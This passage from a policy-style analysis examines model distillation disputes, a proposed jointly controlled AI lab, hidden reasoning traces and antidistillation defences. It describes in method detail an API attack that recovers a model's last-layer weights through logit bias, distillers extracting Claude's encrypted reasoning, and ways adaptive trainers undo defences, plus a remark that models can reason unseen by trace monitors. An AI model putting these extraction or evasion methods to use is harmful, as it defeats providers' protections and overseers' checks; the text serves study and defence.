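The later work, especially reinforcement learning, takes longer, and Moonshot would have had only a few weeks for it. The company could have trained a nearly finished model on Fable's answers, but they would then have had little influence on the rest of its training. So Moonshot could have used Fable's answers, as the agencies say, even if they hardly mattered, as Lambert believes. His view is harder to reconcile with the agencies' word "significant", unless they meant the amount of data rather than its effect.

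China's commerce ministry also relied on the timing. In a statement that Georgetown University's CSET translated, CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said that the US had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. It added that some Chinese models already lead the world, and that many American companies have distilled Chinese ones. (Fortune mentions an American company that used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data.)

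The short interval is a good argument against large gains from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't rule out gains from older models. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of 3.4 million exchanges with earlier versions of Claude. K3's lead on some tests doesn't rule out copying either, because a student model can outperform its teacher. Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

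### Why the contribution is hard to measure

A developer's traffic logs show what someone collected, but not how they used it. Interconnects suspects that a small team ran DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude and that most of the people training DeepSeek's models didn't know about them.

The finished model's answers can also provide evidence. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude when users ask. Lambert explains that a student model trained on another model's text learns which tokens often occur together, including those in the teacher's descriptions of itself. A model that calls itself Claude probably had some of Claude's text in its training data. But a few thousand examples might be enough to produce that habit, and the habit would be no stronger if the same data had also improved the model's programming.

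CNAS's proposed test, training the same model once with the copied answers and once without, would measure their effect directly. It still wouldn't give a single percentage for copying's share of the progress, because the effect of each training stage depends on the others. Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark before its later training. Copied answers alone would raise this to 40%, reinforcement learning alone to 30%, and both together to 70%. Without the copied answers, the finished model would lose 40 points, and without reinforcement learning it would lose 30. Those losses add up to 70 points, although the model gained only 50. Four fifths of the gain would depend on copying and three fifths on the developer's own reinforcement learning, so an accuser and the developer could truthfully cite different figures.

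The researchers would also have to decide what to replace the copied answers with, because a company that lost access to Claude would turn to another source. Comparing K3 with a version that had no replacement data would show how useful example answers are in general. Comparing it with a version trained on the next best source would show what Moonshot gained from Claude in particular. That gain might be small for ordinary programming but large for a skill that only Claude could demonstrate.

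Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company couldn't measure precisely how much copying had improved the models of the three Chinese companies in its February disclosure, but he called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" (Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

### From "main reason" to one factor among several

No one has directly measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' progress, and people who follow the subject closely still disagree widely. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a November Reuters report, cites an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Interconnects said in February that it wouldn't call distillation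 a crucial factor in the later training of Chinese models, and doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

scaling01 looked for signs of copying in the rate of progress. Since about August to October 2025, leading Chinese companies have improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American ones, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but following is also easier than leading, and companies can train specifically for the skills that a popular index measures. scaling01 thinks all of these contributed. The index gives a lot of weight to agents and short programming tasks, and the ECI, which draws on a wider range of tests, shows no such catching up. This suggests progress in particular skills, which is what both copying and training for the tests would produce.

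The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is good at programming but bad at hacking. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so someone who collects their models' answers gets plenty of good code but few working exploits. A model trained on those answers should therefore show the same pattern. The government testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that ordinary customers can't get from those models.

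K3's FrontierMath result weakens this argument. American companies don't block requests for help with mathematics, yet K3 is well behind there too. K3 may do worse on very hard problems of any kind, or Moonshot may have put little effort into teaching it to hack. A better test would compare K3's shortfall on blocked subjects with its shortfall on equally difficult subjects that the companies don't block. scaling01 suggests testing Chinese models on biological and chemical tasks, where the American companies also apply filters.

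### Turning a gap in computing power into time

Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American developers, and copied answers can partly make up for the shortage. Interconnects describes buying answers as one of the few ways a company short of chips can get more computation, and a far easier one than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of computing power but not a tenfold one.

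The rest of a tenfold gap closes as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that improved methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. Suppose a leader has just trained a model with $G$ times as much computation as its rival can afford, and that distillation reduces the rival's needs by a factor of $s$. The rival then matches that model after

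$$t = \frac{\ln(G/s)}{\ln 6} \text{ years}$$

If $G$ is 10 and the rival has no teacher, so that $s = 1$, this takes about 15 months. With a fourfold saving from distillation, it takes about 6 months. The fourfold saving shortens the time by roughly nine months for any gap larger than fourfold. Against a leader with a hundred times as much computation, the rival would still need almost two years with distillation.

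Epoch AI's data include a case to compare with this. GPT-5, from August 2025, took an estimated $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, though Epoch AI labels the figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days later, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 11 times less, and almost matched GPT-5 on the ECI, with a score of 148.2 against 150.0. Over 173 days, a sixfold yearly improvement comes to a factor of

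$$6^{173/365} \approx 2.3$$

which leaves a factor of about 5 to explain. Copied answers could account for some of it, and so could good engineering or training aimed at public tests. If OpenAI had in fact used half as much computation as Epoch AI estimates, the factor would fall to about 2.5. The sixfold figure may also include some benefit from distillation already, because developers had trained many of the models behind such estimates partly on other models' text.

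Copying answers also does not close the rival's gap in chips, which have uses besides the final training run. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that improved methods have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, but he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. scaling01 adds that computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run, and how fast. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could train an equally good model but run only about a tenth as many copies.

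### What a shared key would protect

Key control wouldn't have affected the alleged copying of Fable 5, since Anthropic already kept the weights private. Now that Moonshot has published K3's weights, a key can protect only the abilities that a joint model has and K3 lacks. For other abilities, governments can train their own models on K3's answers. At Moonshot's launch price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of those answers would cost $150,000, and a government with enough chips could generate them itself.

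Rivals also learn from published methods. Moonshot released a technical report and some of its training software along with K3's weights. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, one of the published methods saves about 20% of the computation needed for training. Moonshot AI says that changes to K3's design, training and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. A joint lab could keep its own methods secret, but it could not stop Moonshot or anyone else from publishing similar ones, or restrict access to them once they were published.

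Staff also take methods with them when they leave, including knowledge of which expensive experiments failed. This may be a bigger problem for a joint lab than for a company, because the lab's scientists would come from several member states and many would eventually go home. The other members could refuse to unlock the weights for a state that left the project, but they couldn't take back what its scientists had learned.

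As training becomes more efficient, the key would lose value even if nobody copied anything or changed jobs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for R1. Kimi K2.5 took about 1/170 of the computation that the "Intelsat for AGI" draft allows without approval. If K3 took ten times as much as K2.5, a member could still have trained it without approval.

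Other developers may also discover the same abilities independently. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June, about 100 security professionals signed a protest letter arguing that several other models, including one of Moonshot's, could already find flaws in code in much the same way (Fortune (2026)). Developers also use their own models to speed up development. An early version of K3 did most of the low-level code optimisation for Moonshot's chips in the later stages of K3's development.

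A joint lab could stop the copying of answers entirely by never opening its model to queries. With the tenfold gap and fourfold saving from the earlier example, a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once. A rival that could only query the model would need about 6 months, and one that could do neither would need about 15. On these rough numbers, the key that protects the weights delays a rival by six months, and the ban on queries adds another nine.

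Claude Mythos Preview is a partial comparison, because Anthropic released it only to selected partners in April 2026. scaling01's central projections are that Chinese models will reach its level between late December 2026 and early March 2027, about 9 to 11 months after its release. But Fable 5, which is almost as capable, went on sale to the public two months after Mythos Preview, so rivals could learn from a similar model's outputs for most of that time. A lab that kept all such models closed, as MAGIC would at first, might keep its lead longer.

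## Hidden reasoning: showing users less of what the model produces

A lab can let outsiders use its model and still limit what each query returns. Besides the answer a user reads, a language model produces token probabilities and may write thousands of tokens of reasoning. When it works as an agent, it also sends commands, known as tool calls, to other programs. Libon and colleagues treat showing each of these outputs as a separate choice for the provider. They also include choices about what customers can put in, such as whether they can write the opening words of the model's answer, which Anthropic stopped allowing with Claude Opus 4.6.

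| Output | What it gives a student's trainer | What leading American providers return |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A result to copy, or an answer key for the student's own attempts | The full answer |
| Token probabilities | The teacher's alternatives at every token | Few or none |
| Reasoning trace | The method, step by step | A summary or nothing |
| Tool calls | The order in which an agent carries out a task | Any calls that run on the customer's own computers |

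### Token probabilities

Token probabilities give a trainer the most information per token. In the earlier test of a small Qwen student, methods that used the teacher's probabilities about doubled its mathematics score, while fine-tuning on the teacher's text added less than two points. Probabilities can also reveal some of the model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary API.

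In its last step, a language model turns a list of $h$ numbers, its hidden state $g(x)$, into one score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a table of weights $W$ with $l$ rows and $h$ columns:

$$z = W\,g(x)$$

The scores $z$ then become probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, so the scores can't vary independently. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, every set of three scores lies on the same plane. Once someone has the scores for two different prompts, the scores for any third prompt are a combination of them. In a real model, this happens after $h$ prompts, which reveals the size of the hidden state. The same scores also determine $W$, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

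OpenAI's API didn't return all the scores. It gave the logarithms of the five highest probabilities, but it also let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues gave a large bonus $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite, $R$. If the API reported $y_i$ for one of the four and $y_R$ for the favourite, then

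$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

because the term that turns scores into probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels out. The researchers worked through the whole vocabulary in this way.

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the results. The hidden states of its models ada and babbage had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and recovering their last layers cost about $4 and $12. The researchers also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering its last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another, but didn't do it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities, according to Libon and colleagues.

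This attack copies actual weights, whereas distillation trains new weights to behave similarly. It recovers only the last layer, which in LLaMA 7B has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model, and makes up a smaller share of larger models. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those aren't linear, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. A member of a joint lab couldn't run a model from that layer alone. Still, the attack bypasses key control by recovering locked weights without the key. A joint lab could prevent it by returning no probabilities and not letting members adjust the scores. Some developers use these features to constrain a model's output and would miss them, but most users would never notice. Neither change would stop a member from training a student on the model's text.

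### Which providers hide the reasoning

A reasoning trace is ordinary text. The programmer Ronacher explains that developers train the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer, and that the software uses a marker to send this part to a separate stream. A provider can therefore withhold the trace without changing the model.

OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its models since 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train on the reasoning. Customers can get summaries instead, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway OpenAI Reasoning*. Google briefly showed Gemini's reasoning traces before hiding them too, and Interconnects gives fear of distillation as the likely reason.

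Anthropic did the same a little later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026). Today no setting returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that a different model writes the summaries and that the newest models return them only on request. Customers pay for every reasoning token whether or not they receive a summary. The guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for using summaries.

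A second page, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, names distillation as the misuse. Customers receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it left off. Distillers had found ways to make Claude reveal the encrypted text, and in 2026 Anthropic added checks to prevent that. The checks apply to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 and, on several other models, to accounts opened since 31 August. On some models, the reasoning now works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so a banned distiller can't simply move collected conversations to a new account. Honest customers may also have to change their software, for example if it shortens long conversations by rewriting their earlier parts.

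Developers of open-weight models can't hide anything in this way, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes.

### Training on traces, summaries and bare answers

Two experiments from 2026 measured how much less a student learns when its trainer can't see the teacher's full reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), mainly studies how to alter reasoning traces so that they make poor training data. It also tests whether a trainer could avoid the problem by discarding the traces and keeping the answers. They fine-tuned three small students on the full traces of the 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and separately on its final answers alone. The table shows the percentage of test problems each student solved in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition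 problems).

| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama, 3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

The traces helped most when the student was already good at mathematics. On MATH, they added 34 points to the Qwen student's score but less than 2 to the smallest Llama's.

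The teacher in that experiment was an open model. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3B Llama student with three commercial teachers, whose makers reveal only summaries of the models' reasoning. For comparison, the last row gives the student's scores after training on full traces from the open teacher that Ma and colleagues used.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
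|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Full traces from the open 7B teacher | About 57 | 15.2 |

On GSM8K, the summaries were nearly as useful as the open teacher's full traces. On MATH, the student scored only 1 to 5 points higher with summaries than with bare answers. Full traces did no better, so the student's own limits probably mattered more than the detail missing from the summaries. The table can't show exactly how much is lost by summarizing, because the teachers differ in ability as well as in how much of their output is visible.

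An example in Anthropic's guide shows why a summary can be enough for an easy problem. Someone asks for the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The summary of Claude's reasoning gives the name of the method and all three divisions:

$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147, \qquad 462 = 3 \times 147 + 21, \qquad 147 = 7 \times 21$$

The answer is 21, and a student trained on this summary sees every step that leads to it.

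Longer reasoning traces can harm the student model. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), they noticeably worsened a student's results on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers cut each trace to 8,192 characters.

### Why bare answers teach so little

In one GSM8K problem, an aeroplane has 12 rows of eight seats, and passengers may use only three quarters of each row. The bare answer is "24", the number of seats left empty.

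When a student writes out its working $r$ before its answer $a$, the probability that it gives that answer to the problem $x$ is

$$q(a \mid x) = \sum_r q(r \mid x)\, q(a \mid x, r)$$

where the sum covers every piece of working the student might write. Training on the trace makes good working more likely and also teaches the student to draw the right answer from it. Training on "24" teaches the student to answer with no working at all. It then has to do the whole calculation in the fixed amount of computation it spends on a token or two, instead of writing down the total of 96 seats and using that number in the next step.

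Ma and colleagues let every student write freely before giving its final answer, but students trained on bare answers had learned to skip the working, which partly explains their low scores. Some of the benefit of training on traces may likewise come from learning how to set out a solution. The untrained Llama student's score of 0.8% suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a usable form.

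A trainer with only the teacher's answers could make better use of them in reinforcement learning, by rewarding the student when it reaches the same answer. Neither experiment tried this. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned in a similar way without any traces, but a weaker student might succeed too rarely to learn much. Trainers can also partly reconstruct hidden traces from the summaries and answers that a provider reveals.

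Hiding the reasoning does not prevent some other uses of a teacher model. For example, when a member asks the joint model to grade a student model's attempt, the lab has to return the grade because it is the answer.

### From school mathematics to a state's programme

Governments mostly want more from a model than a single number. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) tested an agent that carries out tasks on websites. They had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 tasks on six sites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and used a model to pick out the 2,322 successful attempts. They then fine-tuned a 9B Qwen model on those attempts and tested it on other tasks from the same sites.

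The student succeeded in 31.0% of the tasks before training, and the teacher in 51.2%. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised the student's score to 33.6%. Adding the teacher's written reasoning about each action to the training data raised it to 41.5%, closing about half of the gap. This reasoning was short, averaging around 1,000 characters per step. The student also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on an office system not seen in training.

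A joint lab couldn't hide the actions of an agent that works on a member's own computers. The result suggests that these actions would be of limited use for training if the lab withheld the reasoning behind them. But a member's staff might want a short explanation of each action before approving it, and in this experiment short explanations were most of what the student needed.

Hidden reasoning would probably hinder a state less than it did these small student models, because a state could start from a much stronger base model, collect far more than a few thousand examples and run its own reinforcement learning. For many tasks, such as writing a program or a legal argument, the answer also contains most of the useful work.

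Hidden reasoning might be a bigger obstacle to a state's distillation on the hardest problems. A short summary would leave out many of the rejected ideas and checks that made DeepSeek's long traces good teaching material. If only the joint model could solve a certain kind of research problem, a member's own model might never reach a correct answer by itself, and would then have nothing to learn from without the joint model's method. School mathematics and ordering a laptop online are not good tests of that case.

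### Traces for inspectors, answers for users

Hiding the reasoning would also make it harder for members to check whether the joint model follows the rules they agreed on for its behaviour, since its answers alone may not show this. For example, if a member asked for advice on a trade dispute with the country that operates the model, the advice might look balanced even if the model's reasoning had put that country's interests first.

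Willison, who builds software with language models, wrote that hiding the details of how a model handles a prompt "feels like a big step backwards". A member state would find it harder than he would to switch to another supplier, because it would own part of the joint model and might run public services on it. Summaries of the reasoning would only partly help, because another model writes them. If the largest member operated both models, the others would have to trust the summaries as well as the answers. If the lab charged for hidden tokens, as Anthropic does, they also couldn't check their bills properly.

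The lab could instead give full traces to inspectors from several member states and only answers to users. Inspectors need far fewer traces than someone training a general model. If the model breaks a rule in one answer out of 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 traces has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the traces averaged 5,355 tokens, like DeepSeek's examples, the sample would contain about 16 million tokens, less than half a percent of the text DeepSeek used to train its students. One person reading 250 words a minute would still need 800 hours to read those roughly 12 million words, so the inspectors would probably need another model to find the suspicious passages.

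Even a sample of this size could teach a student a narrow skill, since Lù and Reddy used only 2,322 successful attempts. The inspectors should therefore read the traces on the lab's own machines and take away only their findings. An inspector might remember a clever method and describe it at home, but couldn't memorise millions of tokens.

Random samples wouldn't settle a dispute over a particular answer. To settle one, the lab could adapt Anthropic's practice of giving customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Each answer would come with its encrypted trace, and the members would split the key among themselves, as they do for the weights. A member that doubted an answer could ask the inspectors to open its trace, which the operator couldn't have deleted because the member would already have the copy. The secure hardware would have to do the encrypting, or the operator could change the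 trace before it was encrypted.

Inspectors couldn't rely on traces alone, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. A harmless trace therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the rules. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes monitoring written reasoning as one of several layers of protection, including safety training and tests of behaviour.

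Users would still ask for reasons. An official who has to defend a decision needs more than a recommendation, and an engineer needs to see why a design is safe. Several recent Claude models may refuse when a user tries to get their internal reasoning into the answer. A joint lab that did the same would have to distinguish such attempts from an official's ordinary request for an explanation. An explanation detailed enough for the official to check would also be useful for training a student model.

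## Antidistillation sampling: altering answers so that they train a student badly

Antidistillation methods alter a model's text so that people can still use it but a student model trained on it performs badly. The American agencies that issued the September 2026 advisory recommended altering answers to suspected collectors in this way. Most later work builds on or tests the method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025).

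### How the method chooses tokens

A provider doesn't know what student someone will train on its answers, so Savani and colleagues use a small stand-in student. They measure its loss on a test of the skill they want to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems. The loss rises as the stand-in gets worse. In principle, the provider could train the stand-in for one step on each candidate for the next token and see whether the loss went up, but this would be far too slow because there are tens of thousands of candidates for every token.

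Some calculus gives the same information cheaply. Let $\ell$ be the stand-in's loss on the test and $q(w)$ the probability it gives to token $w$. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. A training step of size $\eta$ on token $w$ changes the loss by about

$$\eta\;\nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \log q(w)$$

Now suppose the provider instead damages the stand-in slightly, by moving its weights by $\varepsilon\nabla\ell$, the direction that raises the loss. The logarithm of the probability of $w$ then changes by about

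$$\varepsilon\;\nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \log q(w)$$

The two expressions differ only in step size, so the tokens that become more likely when the stand-in is damaged are also the ones that would damage it if it trained on them.

The provider makes the damaged copy once, before it answers any questions. For each new token, it runs the teacher, the stand-in and the damaged copy, and gives every candidate the score

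$$\Delta(w) = \frac{\log q_{\text{damaged}}(w) - \log q(w)}{\varepsilon}$$

It then draws token $w$ with probability proportional to $p(w)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$, where $p(w)$ is the teacher's own probability for that token. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and when $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher's answers don't change.

### The general rule and a small example

Allouah and colleagues show that this method approximates one case of a more general rule. Give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a value $v(x,y)$, which measures how much it would help a student in training. The provider then releases answers according to

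$$p_{\text{released}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\; e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

They prove that no other rule leaves a student with a lower average value under the same limit on departure from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose a model answers a question with a careful explanation 60% of the time and a muddled one 40% of the time. The careful explanation has a training value of 1, and the muddled one has a value of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the careful explanation's weight falls to $0.6 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.22$, while the muddled one's stays at 0.4. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 36% for the careful explanation and 64% for the muddled one.

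Users get more wrong answers as a result if the muddled explanation is wrong more often than the careful one. If the careful one reaches the right answer 95% of the time and the muddled one 80%, the model's accuracy falls from 89% to 85%, or to 83% with $\lambda = 2$.

In real tests, the method hurt the teacher more than that. According to Libon and colleagues, it lowers a student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%, as long as the teacher still solves at least 70% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. That is much better than making the teacher's choices more random. Savani and colleagues found that random noise made the answers useless for training only once the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%, whereas their method did so with the teacher at 70%.

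The sampling can also damage answers in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In one example from Savani and colleagues, the model has to work out a painter's income from selling pictures. At a setting where the teacher was about 71% accurate, its reasoning began by repeating the word "fiber" several times and refusing to discuss painting charges. It then gave a clear solution and the correct total of $1,200. A person could skip the nonsense but might not trust the rest of the answer.

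### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

A provider can also let the teacher reason normally, then rewrite the trace before anyone sees it. Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite the traces, and used an automatic search to find the instructions for it that most impaired the training of stand-in students. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, a reduction of up to 61%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

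A joint lab shouldn't expect that improvement. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriting model had 120 billion, whereas a joint lab would be protecting its strongest model. Allouah and colleagues also tested this kind of rewriting and found it could substantially reduce the quality of the traces.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler method, PART. It removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it.

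The remarks matter because a student learns most from tokens it didn't expect. If the student gives probability $p_i$ to each token $i$ and the teacher's text continues with token $y$, the strength of the push on the student's raw scores is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y}$$

With only two possible tokens, this is about 0.014 if the student gave the correct token a probability of 99%, and 1.27, or 90 times as large, if the student gave it 10%. Ding and colleagues found that students keep giving low probabilities to "Hmm" and "Wait", so these words have a large effect on training although they give a reader almost no information.

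People can follow text that puts conclusions before the steps that lead to them, because they are used to seeing a result before its proof. But a student model trained on such text has to produce the result before it has written down the steps, much like one trained on bare answers.

Training on traces rewritten by PART, rather than on the originals, lowered a 32B student's score on the 2024 AIME from 54.2% to 46.9%, and a 14B student's from 43.8% to 25.8%. The rewriting left the final answers in the traces unchanged, and most of the 31 participants in a survey thought the rewritten traces were about as informative as the originals. A small model can do the rewriting with about 4% more computation. However, the 32B student still learned a great deal, and a state would probably train a much larger one.

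### Cheaper and less visible methods

Antidistillation sampling is slow because it runs extra models for every token. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper method, product-of-experts sampling, which assumes that an answer is valuable to a student if the teacher finds it much more likely than a small model does. Substituting $v = \log p_{\text{teacher}} - \log p_{\text{small}}$ into the general rule gives

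$$p_{\text{released}} \;\propto\; p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{small}}^{\,\lambda}$$

so the released model is a compromise between the two. If the small model in the earlier example gave the careful explanation only 20% of the time, $\lambda = 0.5$ would bring the teacher down from 60% to 38%. The method produced more readable traces than antidistillation sampling, but it works by making a strong model write more like a weak one. Members of a joint lab might object to paying for that.

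Two newer methods try to make the changes harder to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALA, a small add-on trained for the teacher so that no stand-in for the student has to run when someone asks a question. When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was 79–80%, the student scored 47.7% with CALA and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling. The text was also more fluent with CALA.

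*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes TARS, a method that deletes a few sentences from each finished trace. It targets sentences that later reasoning depends on heavily, deleting expressions of uncertainty first, then plans and self-checks. Deleting five sentences from each MATH trace lowered a judge model's quality rating only from 4.62 to 4.34 out of 5, while deleting thirty lowered it to 2.56. The changes are easier for software to spot than for a reader. Perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was about 24% higher for even the lightly cut traces than for the originals when measured with another model. Antidistillation sampling raised it by at most 7% on the same problems.

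| Method | What it alters | Final answers | Extra running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Every token | More errors | Takes 2.9 to 3.9 times as long |
| Product-of-experts sampling | Every token | More errors | Takes 1.6 to 2.3 times as long |
| CALA | Every token | More errors at strong settings | Takes 1.2 times as long |
| Rewriting by Ma and colleagues | The whole trace | Some errors corrected | A large second model rewrites each trace |
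| PART | Wording and order of the trace | Unchanged | About 4% more computation |
| TARS | Deletes sentences from the trace | Unchanged | The teacher processes each trace once more |

The effects on students aren't directly comparable across papers. Allouah et al. and Dao et al. both tested antidistillation sampling on GSM8K with the same teacher and student models. The student scored 34% in one paper and 50.8% in the other, although the teacher's accuracy was similar.

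### Why early results looked too good

Early tests assumed a passive student, whose trainer asks each question once and uses every reply as is. A real trainer can examine the collected text and rely more on the useful parts. Allouah and colleagues compared passive students with adaptive ones that gave more weight to examples with higher estimated value. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

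| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 |

Against antidistillation sampling, the adaptive students scored about 50% higher than the passive ones on both tests. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and the passive student's by 23, but the adaptive student's by only 5. The adaptive students only reweighted text they already had, so a more determined trainer could probably recover more.

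The general rule suggests why this works. The student's best response has the same form as the defence but with the sign reversed, so the student multiplies each example's weight by $e^{\eta v}$. If $\eta$ equals $\lambda$, the two factors cancel and the student gets back the original mix of answers. In the example, 36% and 64% become 60% and 40% again. A real student can only estimate the values and has a limited number of examples, so it doesn't recover everything.

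Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can be judged only against a specified attacker. They define the attacker by the number of queries it can make, the number of distinct prompts it has, and the features of the interface it uses. They tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 prompts, varying the number of queries and the interface features. Basic cleaning of the collected text, which took no extra queries, made the altered answers worth training on at every strength that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. With twice as many queries as prompts, students recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the three mildest strengths. When the attacker could also write the opening words of an answer, larger query budgets brought nearly full recovery at every strength that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

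Altered answers are wrong more often, so an honest user has to repeat some questions, and allowing everyone those extra queries can be enough to undo the defence. Libon and colleagues gave the attacker only as many queries as an honest user would need, and at the stronger settings the student recovered almost completely. A joint lab that raised its members' quotas to make up for worse answers would face this problem.

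Reinforcement learning can undo much of the harm that altered answers do to a student. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen student on answers altered at three strengths, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The two milder settings cut the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on those answers did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one that had never learned from a teacher. Only the strongest setting caused lasting harm, and it cut the teacher's performance by 86%.

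This is consistent with copied answers serving as a cold start for reinforcement learning, since a few flaws in them may not matter much by the end of training. The experiment used very small models and only mathematics, so the effect could differ for a large student or for work without checkable answers. But a state building a serious rival would almost certainly use reinforcement learning, so a test that stops before that stage provides little evidence about the state's final model.

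Some defences have done better against adaptive students. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing their rewritten traces, or putting more weight on the key steps, made the students worse. They didn't test students that were later trained with reinforcement learning. Dao and colleagues found that discarding the oddest traces recovered part of the performance lost to CALA, raising one student from 47.3% to 51.8%. They also list several other countermeasures that nobody has tried against it.

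### Marks that reveal a student's teacher

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still be able to prove it happened by using a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in a model's text. Many watermarks make the model slightly more likely to use certain words, so that software can later recognise its text. A watermark can only reveal distillation if the pattern also appears in the answers of a student trained on that text.

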